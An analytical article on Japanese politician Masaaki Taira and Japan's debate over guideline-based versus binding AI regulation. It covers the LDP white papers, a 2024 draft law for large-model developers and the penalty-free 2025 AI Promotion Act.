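# Masaaki Taira on light-touch versus binding AI regulation

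## Taira's role and the first white paper, 2023

Masaaki Taira is a member of Japan's House of Representatives for the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed the country for most of the time since 1955. In February 2023 he became chairman of the party's new Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs (the AI project team), and from October 2024 to October 2025 he was Digital Minister. He has argued that Japan should attract AI companies by having few binding rules and relying mainly on guidelines. A Nippon.com headline of 27 November 2026, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, suggests that the country is now moving the other way. However, in its first paper, in April 2023, Taira's team had already asked the government to consider binding rules.

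Taira ran a family business before he entered politics. According to *TAIRA Masaaki*, the Digital Agency's official biography from his time as minister, he took a law degree at Waseda University in 1989, became the third president of a fruit and vegetable wholesaler at Tokyo's Ota market in 1996, and won his seat in 2005. Two of his earlier government jobs are relevant to AI. From September 2014, as State Minister in the Cabinet Office (a deputy minister's rank), he handled the National Strategic Special Zones, where the government relaxes regulations so that cities and businesses can try new things. He returned to the same rank in September 2019 with a brief that included IT policy and administrative reform.

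In January 2022 the party put him in charge of a project team on NFTs, digital tokens that record ownership on a blockchain, and the team published a white paper about two months later, on 30 March. TEAMZ, which runs a conference on blockchain businesses, says in its biography of Taira that the paper was "prepared without bureaucratic intervention". A year later he used the same format for AI and worked about as quickly. He was still involved in the party's AI policy in July 2026, when WebX (2026), another industry conference, listed him as chair of the LDP's AI and Web3 subcommittee and head of its cybersecurity headquarters.

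### How a party paper becomes policy

An LDP AI white paper is a set of recommendations from the party to the government, although in many countries "white paper" means a government document. It has no legal force, but it is influential, partly because the LDP reviews bills before the cabinet submits them to the Diet, Japan's parliament, and partly because of timing.

Taira explained the timing to investors and startup founders in Tokyo on 26 April 2026, in a speech reported in the organiser's press release, PR Times' *Former Digital Minister Masaaki Taira* (2026). He said February and March are the months for planting ideas. Project teams finish their papers by late April, before the Golden Week holidays, and the party works them into its growth strategy around the end of May. Two or three weeks later, he said, the government issues that strategy as its own growth strategy or basic policy.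 "When I create a PT (Project Team), it almost becomes national policy," Taira told the audience.

He was promoting his own influence to people who might invest because of it, so his claim warrants some skepticism. But party papers do reach the ministries. The AI project team's second paper, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* ("AI White Paper", 2024), is on the internal affairs ministry's website, labelled "reference material 4-2", which looks like the numbering of a handout for an official meeting. The first paper is a better test of his claim, because the government quickly took up parts of it but not the part on regulation.

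### Guidelines in Japan, a statute in Europe

Soft law means guidelines, standards and codes that authorities expect organisations to follow but that carry no legal penalty. Hard law means binding statutes and regulations, usually enforced through orders or penalties.

Japan had settled on soft law for AI well before Taira's team existed. In slides prepared in 2024, the Cabinet Office traces the approach to a 2016 meeting of G7 information ministers in Kagawa. It explains that because AI is complicated and changes quickly, the government should set goals and use soft law to guide companies towards them without hindering innovation. Various ministries issued non-binding guidelines between 2016 and 2022, according to the law firm Bird & Bird in *Japan's New AI Act*.

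The central text was the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which a government council adopted in 2019. *Japan* (Okada, 2023), a set of slides for a United Nations trade law meeting, lists its three philosophies (dignity, diversity and sustainability) and seven principles, which include privacy, security, fair competition and transparency. The document was not legally binding. No statute covered AI across sectors, and AI used in medicine or transport was subject to the existing laws for those fields.

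The European Union chose binding law. The European Commission's 2021 draft, which already had four risk levels, was the version available to Japanese politicians in early 2023. The final text, the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024), applies directly in every member state, as eDiscovery Today's *Japan’s AI Promotion Bill* (2025) notes in comparing it with Japan's later law. The Act sets stricter duties for riskier systems and separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. The 2021 draft had no specific rules for such models; European lawmakers added them during the negotiations.

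| Category in the EU AI Act | Examples | Main duties | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; manipulation that exploits vulnerable people | Total ban | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| High risk | AI for hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, border control | Risk management, data quality checks, documentation, logs, human oversight | €15 million or 3% |
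| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | €15 million or 3% |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, most video game AI | None of the above | None for these uses |
| General-purpose models | Large language models | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data; for the most capable, also risk testing and incident reports | €15 million or 3% |

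Smaller companies face the lower of the two amounts. For a large technology company, the percentage applies, and 7% of worldwide turnover can be billions of euros. Japan's guidelines had nothing comparable.

### The April 2023 white paper

Taira's team first met on 3 February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared, and had a full draft by 30 March. That draft, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), lists seven hearings. Officials from the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency attended the first, along with a lawyer who briefed the team on AI policy in Japan and abroad. Later hearings included academics, among them the University of Tokyo's Yutaka Matsuo, and representatives of Sony's computer science laboratory, the Japanese AI developer Preferred Networks, Microsoft Japan and Stability AI. The witness at a session on AI risk and governance was a co-founder of Robust Intelligence, an AI security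 firm. No consumer group, trade union or human rights organisation is on the list. A working group of four lawyers, including Okada, and a McKinsey consultant helped sort the issues and write the text.

Most of the paper is about growth, and a recurring concern is that Japan was falling behind. Japan had ranked 29th of 63 countries in digital competitiveness according to IMD, a Swiss business school, and last on some items, including the use of data. At CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, authors from China accounted for 45% of the previous year's papers, those from the United States for 21%, and those from Japan for 1.5%. About 21% of Japanese companies had adopted AI, against 44% of American ones. The United States had announced $2.6 billion for AI computing resources and data, and Britain £900 million for supercomputing. The Japanese government had produced or updated an AI strategy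 every year from 2019 to 2022 but had no plan for a 2023 edition.

The team asked for a new national strategy and a single body to direct it. The experts it consulted agreed that Japan could not easily produce a competitive model on its own in the short term, so the team wanted Japanese developers to build on foreign models for the time being while the state kept investing in basic research, computing power and Japanese-language data. It also wanted ministries to start pilot projects at once, such as having AI draft ministers' answers to questions in the Diet.

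In the last chapter, on regulation, the team described Japan's policy since 2019 as imposing "as little legal regulation as possible" (なるべく法規制を課さず). It wrote that the premises of that policy were changing greatly because foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) were spreading faster than anyone had expected. *The AI White Paper* (2023), the Liberal Democratic Party's English slides, concludes that "it is time to reassess the distance" between Japan's rules and those of Europe and the United States.

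The team concluded that the risks of deliberately choosing a framework wholly unlike the Western ones would come to outweigh the benefits. Its reasons were that AI products would increasingly cross borders, that the leading foundation models ran on mostly European or American platforms, and that security risks, including military use, were growing. The timing is a little unclear, because the March draft has いずれ ("eventually" or "sooner or later"), whereas the party's full English version has "in the near future". Either the translator made the timing more immediate or the team did so before publication, and the difference matters for a government deciding whether to act that year.

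It then named three areas in which the government should examine measures "including legal regulation":

- **Serious human rights violations.** The wider risk category behind this one took in health and safety as well. The team's examples were criminal use of AI, systems that exploit children or disabled people, state surveillance of citizens and invasion of privacy.
- **National security.** Here the team listed military use, cyberattacks, leaks of data and technology abroad, disinformation, and foreign AI products with hidden spying functions.
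- **Interference in democracy.** Foreign powers might use AI to meddle in elections, or deepfakes of politicians might mislead voters. The team also worried about floods of machine-written comments on draft laws.

The LDP team asked for study that could expressly lead to hard law, although the Japanese government had not been considering any general hard law on AI. The proposal was not a bill, and it included no duties, penalties or regulator and set no date. It also differed from the EU AI Act, which excludes military and national security uses, by giving security its own heading.

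In the same chapter, the team wrote that updating the law was very important, but that hard law alone could not cover every gap in such a fast-moving field. The government should combine it, the team said, with guidelines and standards that it could revise as the technology and its uses changed. The team suggested guidelines for copyright and generative AI. It also complained about old rules that held AI back, such as requirements for paper documents, visual inspection or on-site staff, and about incumbents who used political friction to keep newcomers out. It wanted faster use of regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test products with some rules relaxed. Overall, the team proposed new law for a few grave dangers, if study showed the need, and fewer obstacles for everyone else.

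The argument for moving closer to the West has a weakness on trade. A Japanese company that sells an AI system in the EU has to meet EU rules whatever Tokyo does. A similar law at home would spare it from working to two different standards, but would put the same burden on firms that never export. The argument also treated Europe and the United States as a pair. The team wrote that the two had begun to aim for compatible legal systems, which was a reasonable hope in early 2023 but did not come true. A year later, the Cabinet Office slides put them in separate categories. The EU had broad hard law, while the United States had mostly voluntary commitments, with binding reporting duties for developers of the largest models, chiefly on security grounds. Japan could therefore differ greatly from the EU and still be fairly close to the United States. Tech Monitor, relaying a Reuters report, described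 the government as wanting an approach closer to the American one. The security argument holds up better, since a deepfake can damage a Japanese election whatever rules other countries have.

The government acted on only some of the team's proposals. In May 2023 it set up an AI Strategy Council under Matsuo, one of the team's witnesses, which partly met the call for a command post. Its approach to regulation did not change. The council's 2023 summary still put voluntary efforts by businesses first, according to *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. In June the council told two ministries to merge their existing guidelines and update them for generative AI, which led to the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. Abroad, Japan used its G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima AI Process, which fits the team's request for an active part in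 international rule-making. The LDP's 2024 paper calls the first one "the beginning of everything", the Big Bang of Japanese AI. There is some truth in that for strategy and organisation, but the first paper led to no hard law in 2023.

### "As few regulations as possible"

Taira's best-known statement of his position sounds quite different. He said Japan was "not thinking of implementing strict regulation" and would have "as few regulations as possible". The quotation circulates through CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, which credits a report by Nikkei Asia. *Japan Goes Light on AI Regulation to Court Investment*, in Communications of the ACM, appears to summarise the same report, which covers Japan's effort to lure AI investment away from Europe and elsewhere.

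The remark seems to date from June 2024, over a year after the white paper. Best of AI's *Japan Aims to Become Most AI-Friendly Nation, Countering EU Regulations* (2024) summarizes a Tech Times article that looks like the same story and dates it 19 June 2024. That date also fits CoinGeek's mention of OpenAI's Tokyo office, which opened in April 2024, and Taira's promotion of Japan by then as the "most AI-friendly country" in the world. He was in effect answering prospective investors, explaining that the subject had come up because "we are asked that question from overseas tech companies quite often."

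Read literally, the remark and the paper do not contradict each other. "As few as possible" does not mean none, and a narrow law against, say, AI interference in elections need not be "strict regulation" of the industry. The team never asked for a general AI law like Europe's. Its next white paper, of April 2024, called for "minimum necessary measures" on AI models (quoted in Japan Up Close, 2024), and Taira's phrase could be a plainer way of saying the same thing.

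The two positions are harder to reconcile on the value of differing from European rules. In 2023 the team treated the difference as a growing disadvantage that would eventually outweigh the benefit. In 2024 Taira presented it to foreign companies as a reason to come to Japan. His wording also closely resembles the phrase his team had used for the old policy, whose premises it thought were weakening.

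Some of this difference is surely due to the audience, because nobody courting investors opens with the laws he may need later. Some of it is probably due to America, since a light regime looks much less isolated when the United States takes a similar approach. The 2023 chapter may also have owed more to the lawyers in the working group than to Taira. The paper is a team's text that he released as chairman, while the remark is his own, so they do not settle whether he had changed his mind by 2024 or had never been as worried about isolation as the paper suggested.

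## The most AI-friendly country and a draft binding law, 2024

Taira's LDP team published its second white paper on 11 April 2024 under the slogan 世界一AIフレンドリーな国へ ("towards the world's most AI-friendly country"). The team defined this as the country that understands AI best and where it is easiest to research, develop and deploy AI. The government later borrowed the idea in its summary of the AI Promotion Act, where it wrote of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

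The definition does not mention regulation. The team treated guidelines as the normal way to reach the goal, but also asked the government for binding duties on the most dangerous models. *Can Japan Become the 'World's Most AI-friendly Country'?*, an October 2024 article by three researchers in The Diplomat, called the team's paper "overwhelmingly growth-oriented". That description fits most of the paper, but not its request for a law.

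The team had held 33 meetings since April 2023 and consulted more than 80 experts, including the heads of OpenAI and NVIDIA. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft also appeared. As in 2023, no consumer group or trade union is on the list. One witness from outside industry, the Canadian deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, spoke about policy for advanced AI in March 2024, when the team had already seen a draft law.

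### The case for guidelines

The argument starts with the speed of AI, which the team had already stressed in 2023. Rigid rules may lag behind, whereas ministries can revise guidelines quickly. They have done so with the AI Guidelines for Business, which had reached version 1.2 by March 2026, according to the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group. But a statute need not contain the technical detail. In a May 2024 paper, the Cabinet Office described the EU as combining broad law with standards that could supply the specifics, and standards bodies can revise those too. The speed of AI is therefore a better reason to keep details out of a law than to have no law.

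The team also wanted rules to depend on risk, since software that summarises meeting minutes can do far less harm than software that drives a car. The EU AI Act sorts AI by risk too, so this principle does not favour Japan's approach over Europe's. It does not settle whether the duties for dangerous uses should be voluntary.

Here the team could point to Japan's existing laws for fields such as medicine, finance and driving, and it asked the government to check whether these needed changes for AI. In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, the US think tank NBR describes Japan's actual system as guidelines for everyone, combined with binding amendments to sector laws where a risk requires them. However, sector laws work best on the companies that use AI. A financial regulator can question a bank about its loan software, but in early 2024 no Japanese regulator had the job of examining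 the general-purpose model the software was built on.

The team thought unclear rules were keeping some companies from trying AI. It listed four reasons organisations hesitated: they did not know what AI could do, had no structure for introducing it, worried about risks and about breaking rules, or found the services inadequate. Only the third involves regulation, and the remedy is clearer rules. The team therefore asked the government to explain how privacy, copyright, medical and legal-services rules apply to AI, and to answer companies' questions quickly. A clear statute could also provide this clarity, perhaps better, because a company that follows a voluntary guideline cannot be sure that a court will think it did enough.

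The public had doubts too. To support the AI Promotion Act, the government's outline of the bill cited a 2023 KPMG survey on trust in AI. Only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules and laws made AI safe to use, compared with 39% in Germany and 74% in China. The survey also found that 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation.

Japan's shrinking workforce gave the team another reason for urgency, since AI, and in time robots, could do work for which employers cannot find people. That is a strong reason to use more AI. It is less clearly a reason to avoid legislation, because Japan had hardly any AI law and also used little AI. Survey figures in the same government outline put the share of individuals using generative AI at 9% in Japan, 35% in Germany, 46% in the United States and 56% in China, which had had binding rules for generative AI services since August 2023.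 Among companies the share was 47% in Japan and 73% in Germany. The EU AI Act was not yet in force, so the German figures say little about the effect of strict law, but something other than regulation was evidently holding Japan back. (The researchers in The Diplomat cite a much rosier figure, 82% of Japanese businesses against 61% of American ones, which includes pilots and partial projects.)

The team's remaining claim was that a country with the world's most reasonable balance between rules and innovation would attract talent and investment. By October 2024, according to The Diplomat, Microsoft had promised $2.9 billion over two years for data centres and cloud services in Japan, and Amazon's cloud business had promised 2.26 trillion yen. Taira later spoke of six to seven trillion yen going into AI data centres, according to the Boston Global Forum (2026).

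It is hard to know how much of this came from light regulation. The Diplomat article also credits Japan's copyright law, which lets companies train models on protected works without permission. The team cited a forecast that demand for servers and storage would grow by 15.8% a year in Japan until 2030, against 12.9% worldwide, which would attract data centres under most regulatory regimes. The article also relays a concern that Japanese AI companies could face restrictions in EU and US markets if authorities there considered Japan's rules too lax.

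All of this assumes that companies will follow guidelines they are free to ignore. Japanese officials have some reason to expect that they will. The International Bar Association's *Japan’s emerging framework for responsible AI* describes the guidelines as part of an administrative tradition of "regulation by guidance", and NBR points to cooperation between government and industry and to social accountability. Those pressures are presumably weaker on a developer in California or Hangzhou with few staff in Tokyo.

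### Between Europe and the United States

The team contrasted the EU and the United States much as the Cabinet Office did, saying that the EU's law mainly addressed human rights and the American rules mainly addressed national security. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had made voluntary commitments to the US government in July 2023 and eight more followed in September, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024). President Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October. The team's proposal for Japan was much closer to the American approach than to the EU's. It used guidelines as the base, with a minimum of hard law where the size of a risk or developments abroad required it.

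Japan's main international project, the Hiroshima AI Process, suited this position. In October 2023 the G7 leaders published its guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code's recommended measures include testing models, reporting publicly on their capabilities and limits, and sharing information about incidents. The LDP team noted that each country could enforce the code by law or leave it to self-regulation, and that Japan had chosen guidelines. By May 2024, 49 countries and regions had joined a "Friends Group" of supporters. The freedom to choose probably helped, since joining did not commit governments to legislation.

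The draft law's writers saw events abroad differently. In their February 2024 slides, which are on Taira's website, they argued that Europe, the United States and China were all moving to hard law for frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose ones), while Japan still relied mainly on soft law. For the United States, they cited a January 2024 Commerce Department proposal that would have required cloud companies to report certain transactions for training powerful models, with criminal penalties for violations. They acknowledged that Biden's order itself bound only federal agencies.

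Both readings were defensible at the time. The American reporting rules were far narrower than the EU AI Act but were still meant to be binding, so an approach "close to the United States" in early 2024 could still include hard law.

### The draft basic law for responsible AI

Five volunteers from the team's working group wrote the draft: four lawyers, including Okada and Keiji Tonomura, and Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University. On 16 February 2024 they presented it to the team as an outline, with no articles and many open questions. The same month, Nikkei reported that the party would propose a law within the year, with penalties for developers such as OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Japan’s ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*.

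The drafters worried mainly that the government would lack information. They imagined a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process launching a service in Japan. The government would know nothing about the model's specifications, training data or security, and could barely assess the risk. They also imagined trouble with an American or European model. Its developer would answer first to Western authorities with legal powers, and the Japanese government would learn less, and later, while the damage spread.

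Under the draft law, the government would designate which developers were covered, based on the scale and purpose of their foundation models. The drafters did not mean to include small models or startups, according to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft* (2024). They did not set a threshold, but suggested it could be based on the number of parameters, the training data or general-purpose use. The EU set the threshold for its strictest model duties at 10²⁵ floating-point operations in training, and the Cabinet Office cited an estimate that GPT-4 had taken about twice that. The drafters also had not decided whether developers must notify the government themselves, or whether the law should cover only models used in services offered in Japan.

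**What they would have to do.** Designated developers would have seven duties:

1. Test safety in especially high-risk areas, both in-house and with outsiders, for instance by red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).
2. Share information about risks with other companies and the government.
3. Invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
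4. Have third parties find and report vulnerabilities.
5. Adopt ways of notifying users that generative AI is in use.
6. Publish the model's capabilities and limits.
7. Promote research on the risks AI poses to society.

The drafters took all seven duties from the American voluntary commitments and set the two lists side by side in their slides. They dropped an eighth commitment, to develop AI that helps solve society's greatest challenges. Japanese law would therefore have required Google or OpenAI to do roughly what they had already promised the White House, so the extra burden would have been fairly low. Some of the duties would have been hard to enforce. For example, it is unclear how little research on social risks a company could do before it broke the law.

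The law would state the duties only in general terms, and companies or industry associations would write the standards, such as how often to red-team a model. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute calls this co-regulation, in which the government defines what to do and the private sector determines how. The drafters' precedents were the technical standards that support the EU AI Act and Japan's law on the transparency of digital platforms. The design addresses the team's objection to rigid rules quite well, but the few companies able to build such models might largely set their own standards. The drafters left open whether other interested parties should help write them.

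Developers would send regular compliance reports to the government or a third party such as Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI). The government would review the reports, publish its findings and, in some cases, ask for corrections. If a developer neglected its duties or an incident occurred, officials could demand further reports and carry out on-site inspections.

AISI was hardly ready for such a role. The government had founded it that same month, after an urgent proposal from Taira's team in December 2023, and housed it in a public IT agency. It was the third such institute, after Britain's and America's. Kenji Hiramoto, its deputy director, told a seminar in July 2024 that AISI gave technical support to government regulators and was not a regulator itself. He said it had 25 or 26 staff, compared with about 60 at the EU's AI Office.

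The drafters proposed surcharges (administrative fines) and criminal penalties, leaving the amounts for later, but their slides differ on what would trigger them. One slide lists breaches of the reporting duty or an order. The summary slide, which Taira's team attached to its white paper, lists breaches of "duties" or orders. Under the narrower wording, a developer with poor security would face no penalty as long as it reported properly and obeyed any order to improve. Atsumi & Sakai's researchers read the draft narrowly. They also noted that, unlike the EU's rules, it would not immediately ban models or services because of their content.

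Taira's team endorsed the idea but not every detail, and the wording of its white paper becomes firmer as it goes on. In the opening chapter, the team wrote that the government needed to consider minimal legal measures for AI with extremely large risks. In the chapter on safety, it called minimum legal duties on safety and transparency "necessary" for AI development that could threaten the public. It formally recommended that the government establish a minimum legal framework for extremely high-risk models, drawing on the volunteers' draft. The team saw no contradiction with its slogan, because it believed a safe environment encourages people to develop and use AI. It set no date for the law, although it wanted a plan on disinformation by that summer.

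### One developer under the guidelines and the draft

The guidelines include expectations for advanced AI that largely follow the Hiroshima AI Process. A hypothetical American company whose chatbot runs on one of the world's largest models and has millions of Japanese users would therefore have faced similar demands on paper under either regime.

| | AI Guidelines for Business | Draft basic law |
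|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All businesses that develop, provide or use AI | Designated developers of very large models |
| Safety testing | Expected | Legal duty, to standards written by industry |
| Regular reports to the government | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| After an incident | Company should respond and share information | Officials can also demand reports and inspect |
| If the company refuses | No penalty | Surcharge or criminal penalty, amount undecided |

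If criminals get the model to write working attacks on hospital networks, under the guidelines the company should have tested for this, and should now fix the problem and share what it knows. But it faces no penalty if it deals with Washington first and sends Tokyo a brief statement three weeks later. Under the draft law, Japanese officials could demand its test results at once and ask for corrections, and a refusal to report could lead to a fine or prosecution.

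In practice they could hardly inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. Their leverage would come from the company's Tokyo office and its Japanese revenue. They would have much less leverage over a company from outside the Hiroshima AI Process with no office in Japan, even though such companies were one of the drafters' two reasons for wanting a law.

The focus on large models could also be challenged. Hiroki Habuka reports in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* that a government study group later rejected rules that applied only to large foundation models, and wanted any future regulation to be based on actual risk rather than size. DeepSeek, a strong and cheap Chinese model that drew wide attention in January 2025, lends some support to that objection, because a threshold based on training computation might not have covered it.

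In mid-2024, though, a law still looked likely. Habuka notes that a Cabinet Office paper in May also recommended new rules for large foundation models. On 1 August Prime Minister Fumio Kishida said that any new legislation would be friendly to innovation and business, as Japan Up Close reported. Three of the five drafters also had seats on the bodies advising the government. The minutes of a joint meeting that December, the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), list Okada on the AI Strategy Council and Tonomura and Ikegai on the study group working out what the law should contain.

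## Digital Minister while Japan passed a law without penalties, 2024 to 2025

Taira was Digital Minister from 1 October 2024, when Shigeru Ishiba formed his cabinet, to 21 October 2025. During that time, Japan passed the AI Promotion Act, its first general law on AI, which contains no penalties. Another minister was responsible for the bill, though Taira had led his party's AI work and the government described the law's aim in much the same terms as his slogan.

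At the joint meeting of 26 December 2024, Ishiba asked Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, to take the lead, with Taira and other ministers cooperating, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Kiuchi also chaired the meetings at which ministries coordinated their AI work, with Taira as adviser. Their remarks at the May 2025 meeting suggest how they divided the work. Kiuchi described the Diet's debate on the bill, while Taira talked about getting ministries to use AI (Cabinet Office of Japan, *ＡＩ戦略推進関係省庁会議（第 2 回）議事要旨*, 2025).

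### Taira's statements as minister

Taira stated his position most clearly on 4 February 2025, when the government's two AI panels met to approve their report on the planned law. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), he said Japan's policy was to become "the world's most AI-friendly country" by minimising risks and maximising benefits, and that this basic stance would not waver. He had attributed the slogan to the LDP's project team in December, but now presented it as national policy. Sakamaki (2025), in *Japan's light-touch regulatory plans back 'most AI-friendly nation' ambitions*, connected the remark with the government's plans for a light-touch AI law and looser data rules for AI.

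Taira did not mention penalties on either occasion. Both times he turned quickly to the state's own use of AI, which was his job. He argued that a country with a shrinking population could not maintain its public services without AI. His agency was developing a prototype analysis tool with the police, and it wrote guidelines on how ministries should buy and use generative AI. In May it asked every ministry to appoint a chief AI officer. Suppliers that want government contracts have a good reason to meet such guidelines, so procurement gave Taira some influence over companies even without a statute.

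He had less influence over the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On 1 February 2025 he told an audience in Nago, Okinawa, that the issue was "whether personal information is properly protected" and that Japan's privacy regulator should respond if necessary. Asia Business Daily reported the remarks in *Taiwan Followed by Japan Issues Deepfake Warning*, citing the broadcaster NHK. The government asked officials not to use the service. On 6 February it also warned ministries that DeepSeek kept its data in China, under Chinese law, as Habuka reports for CSIS. Private companies faced no restrictions, and many were soon adapting the model for their own products.

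For DeepSeek, Taira relied on binding law that Japan already had. The privacy law covers foreign services and has penalties, so it is a reasonable tool for protecting personal data. It does not address the complaint raised in the Diet that DeepSeek called the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, inherently Chinese. Ishiba answered that the coming legislation would let the government start with guidance and take stronger measures if guidance failed.

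A harder case arose in Taira's last month as minister, when OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 and clips imitating famous anime characters soon filled social media. OpenAI required rights holders to opt out if they did not want their characters used. Kiuchi, who was also responsible for intellectual property, said the Cabinet Office had asked OpenAI on 6 October to prevent infringement, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025).

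Taira discussed the subject at his press conference the next day (Digital Agency, *平大臣記者会見(令和7年10月7日)*, 2025). According to a machine-generated summary, he said the government would require OpenAI to comply with Japanese rules, and he stressed transparency and voluntary compliance by technology companies. On television on 12 October, he said the government had asked OpenAI to switch to an opt-in system, and that there should be a way to pay rights holders whose characters appear. The government had also asked for a way to have content deleted, and OpenAI had agreed, according to The Japan Times (2025).

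That was a fairly quick result for a request with no order behind it, but it is hard to tell how much was due to the request, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already floated opt-in controls on 3 October. At the end of the month, after Taira had left office, content companies said in a joint statement that they still could not confirm whether this was official company policy. By then CODA, a group that fights piracy of Japanese content abroad, had told OpenAI in *OpenAI 社に「Sora 2」の運用に関する要望書を提出* (2025) that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance and that no opt-out system removes liability. It also demanded that OpenAI stop training on CODA members' works without permission.

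Taira had publicly asked a foreign company to change how its product worked, which is more interventionist than "as few regulations as possible" suggests. Officials also hinted that they might use the AI Promotion Act if OpenAI did not comply voluntarily, according to Hypebeast's *Irreplaceable Treasures* (2025). But the Act would have let them do little more than open an inquiry and issue formal guidance. Copyright law was the more serious threat because it allows injunctions, damages and criminal penalties, but rights holders mostly have to start those cases themselves.

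### Why the bill had no penalties

The study group on AI law began work in August 2024 and heard 15 witnesses, including Google, Meta, Microsoft Japan, the city of Kobe and several academics. Unlike Taira's party team, it included a consumer organisation as a member. It issued its conclusions jointly with the AI Strategy Council in the Cabinet Office's *中間とりまとめ* (2025) ("Interim Report").

The panels acknowledged the main advantage of penalties, which is that authorities can compel a company to act. Against this, they wrote that penalties might hold back the field and that precise rules take time to draft, because a law that restricts people's rights must be clear. The panels then made two claims that favoured a law without penalties:

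- Japanese companies take legal compliance so seriously that new rules could make them hesitate over research and services more than necessary.
- A statute can exert some discipline simply by stating what companies have to do, even if nothing happens to those that don't.

They concluded that the law should restrict businesses only where voluntary efforts could not be expected to work.

Both claims are plausible for large Japanese companies but much less convincing for foreign ones, which, as the panels noted, supply most of the generative AI used in Japan. If domestic firms obey the law anyway, penalties matter mainly for companies that don't. The panels responded that the rules should expressly cover foreign providers and that officials could approach them through any offices they have in Japan.

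The panels doubted that size was a good basis for regulation and preferred to start from existing laws. They drew up a table matching each type of risk to the statutes that cover it. For example, deepfake fraud falls under the criminal code, and a faulty self-driving car under product liability law. For the risk that humans lose control of artificial general intelligence, the table lists なし ("none") under relevant laws. The panels left the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks to the security ministries for further study. Yet Taira's team had thought minimum legal duties were necessary specifically for extreme risks.

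Habuka gives several reasons for the retreat from the plans of early 2024: AI risks are complex, tests of advanced models are still limited, and the new Trump administration was relaxing American rules. The LDP had also lost its lower house majority in October 2024, which made ambitious bills harder to pass. But the panels published their draft on 26 December, before Trump took office. His election and his promise to repeal Biden's AI order may well have influenced them, but the repeal itself happened after the draft was published. By 20 January 2025, Jiji Press was reporting that the government would forgo penalties and would instead be able to publish the names of offending companies (*日本:国会提出予定のAI法案、人権侵害などに関わったAI事業者名を公表できるようにする方針*, 2025).

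A four-week public consultation drew 4,557 comments. About 2,000 individuals sent more than 4,000 of them, and roughly three quarters of these were about subjects such as disinformation and regulation. Another 340 came from 38 companies and organisations, many of which asked the government to avoid excessive investigations or certification. Officials added some points to the report, including examples of foreign labelling rules for AI content, but said its substance had not changed.

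Okada, Tonomura and Ikegai all approved this report without objection, a year after helping to draft the binding law. They may not have changed their minds, since people often accept a group text they would have written differently. According to the minutes, which do not name speakers, one member said the state's duty to protect lives, property and rights could sometimes outweigh short-term innovation.

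### What the AI Promotion Act does

The cabinet submitted the bill on 28 February 2025. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer who sat on the study group, wrote in his firm's newsletter that the law was short, at 28 articles, but set out Japan's attitude to AI. In April, a committee of the House of Representatives attached a non-binding resolution, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025). The committee asked the government to weigh the benefits of adopting AI as well as minimise its risks, to act against deepfake pornography, especially of children, and to promote research on aligning AI with human values and purposes.

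The Diet passed the bill on 28 May. Most of it took effect on 4 June, and the parts on the strategy headquarters and the basic plan followed on 1 September. The official English text is Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025).

| Provision | What it does | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
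| Article 7 | Businesses that develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures | No penalty |
| Article 13 | The government issues guidelines in line with international norms | No penalty |
| Article 16 | The government gathers information, analyses cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and gives guidance and advice | No order, inspection or fine |
| Article 18 | The cabinet adopts a basic plan for AI | Not applicable; the plan directs government policy |
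| Articles 19 to 24 | The prime minister chairs an AI strategy headquarters that includes every minister | Not applicable |

The duty in Article 7 is stronger than those for universities and citizens, who only have to "endeavor" to cooperate. But the Act does not specify what cooperation involves, so it is unclear whether a company has to hand over its safety tests or only answer letters.

If recruitment software keeps rejecting women, Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act lets officials collect information, analyse what went wrong, advise the developer and the employers who use the software, and warn the public. If the developer refuses to change the software, officials have to use another statute, such as employment law, because the Act gives them no power to order a correction. Despite the January report, the Act doesn't expressly let them name the company either, although Article 16 allows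 the government to provide information and take "other necessary measures", which might cover naming it.

The Act bans no uses of AI and has no tiers of risk. Its definition of AI is broad, and the same general duty applies to a shop using a chatbot and to the developer of a frontier model. A review clause requires the government to take further measures if it finds them necessary, but sets no date for the review.

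The Act omits the February 2024 draft's designation of large developers, along with their specific safety duties, compulsory reports, on-site inspections and fines. The government still wants information, and the Act is some improvement because it provides a legal basis for requesting it, but the government cannot compel an answer and has to rely on cooperation.

### Changes in Europe and the United States

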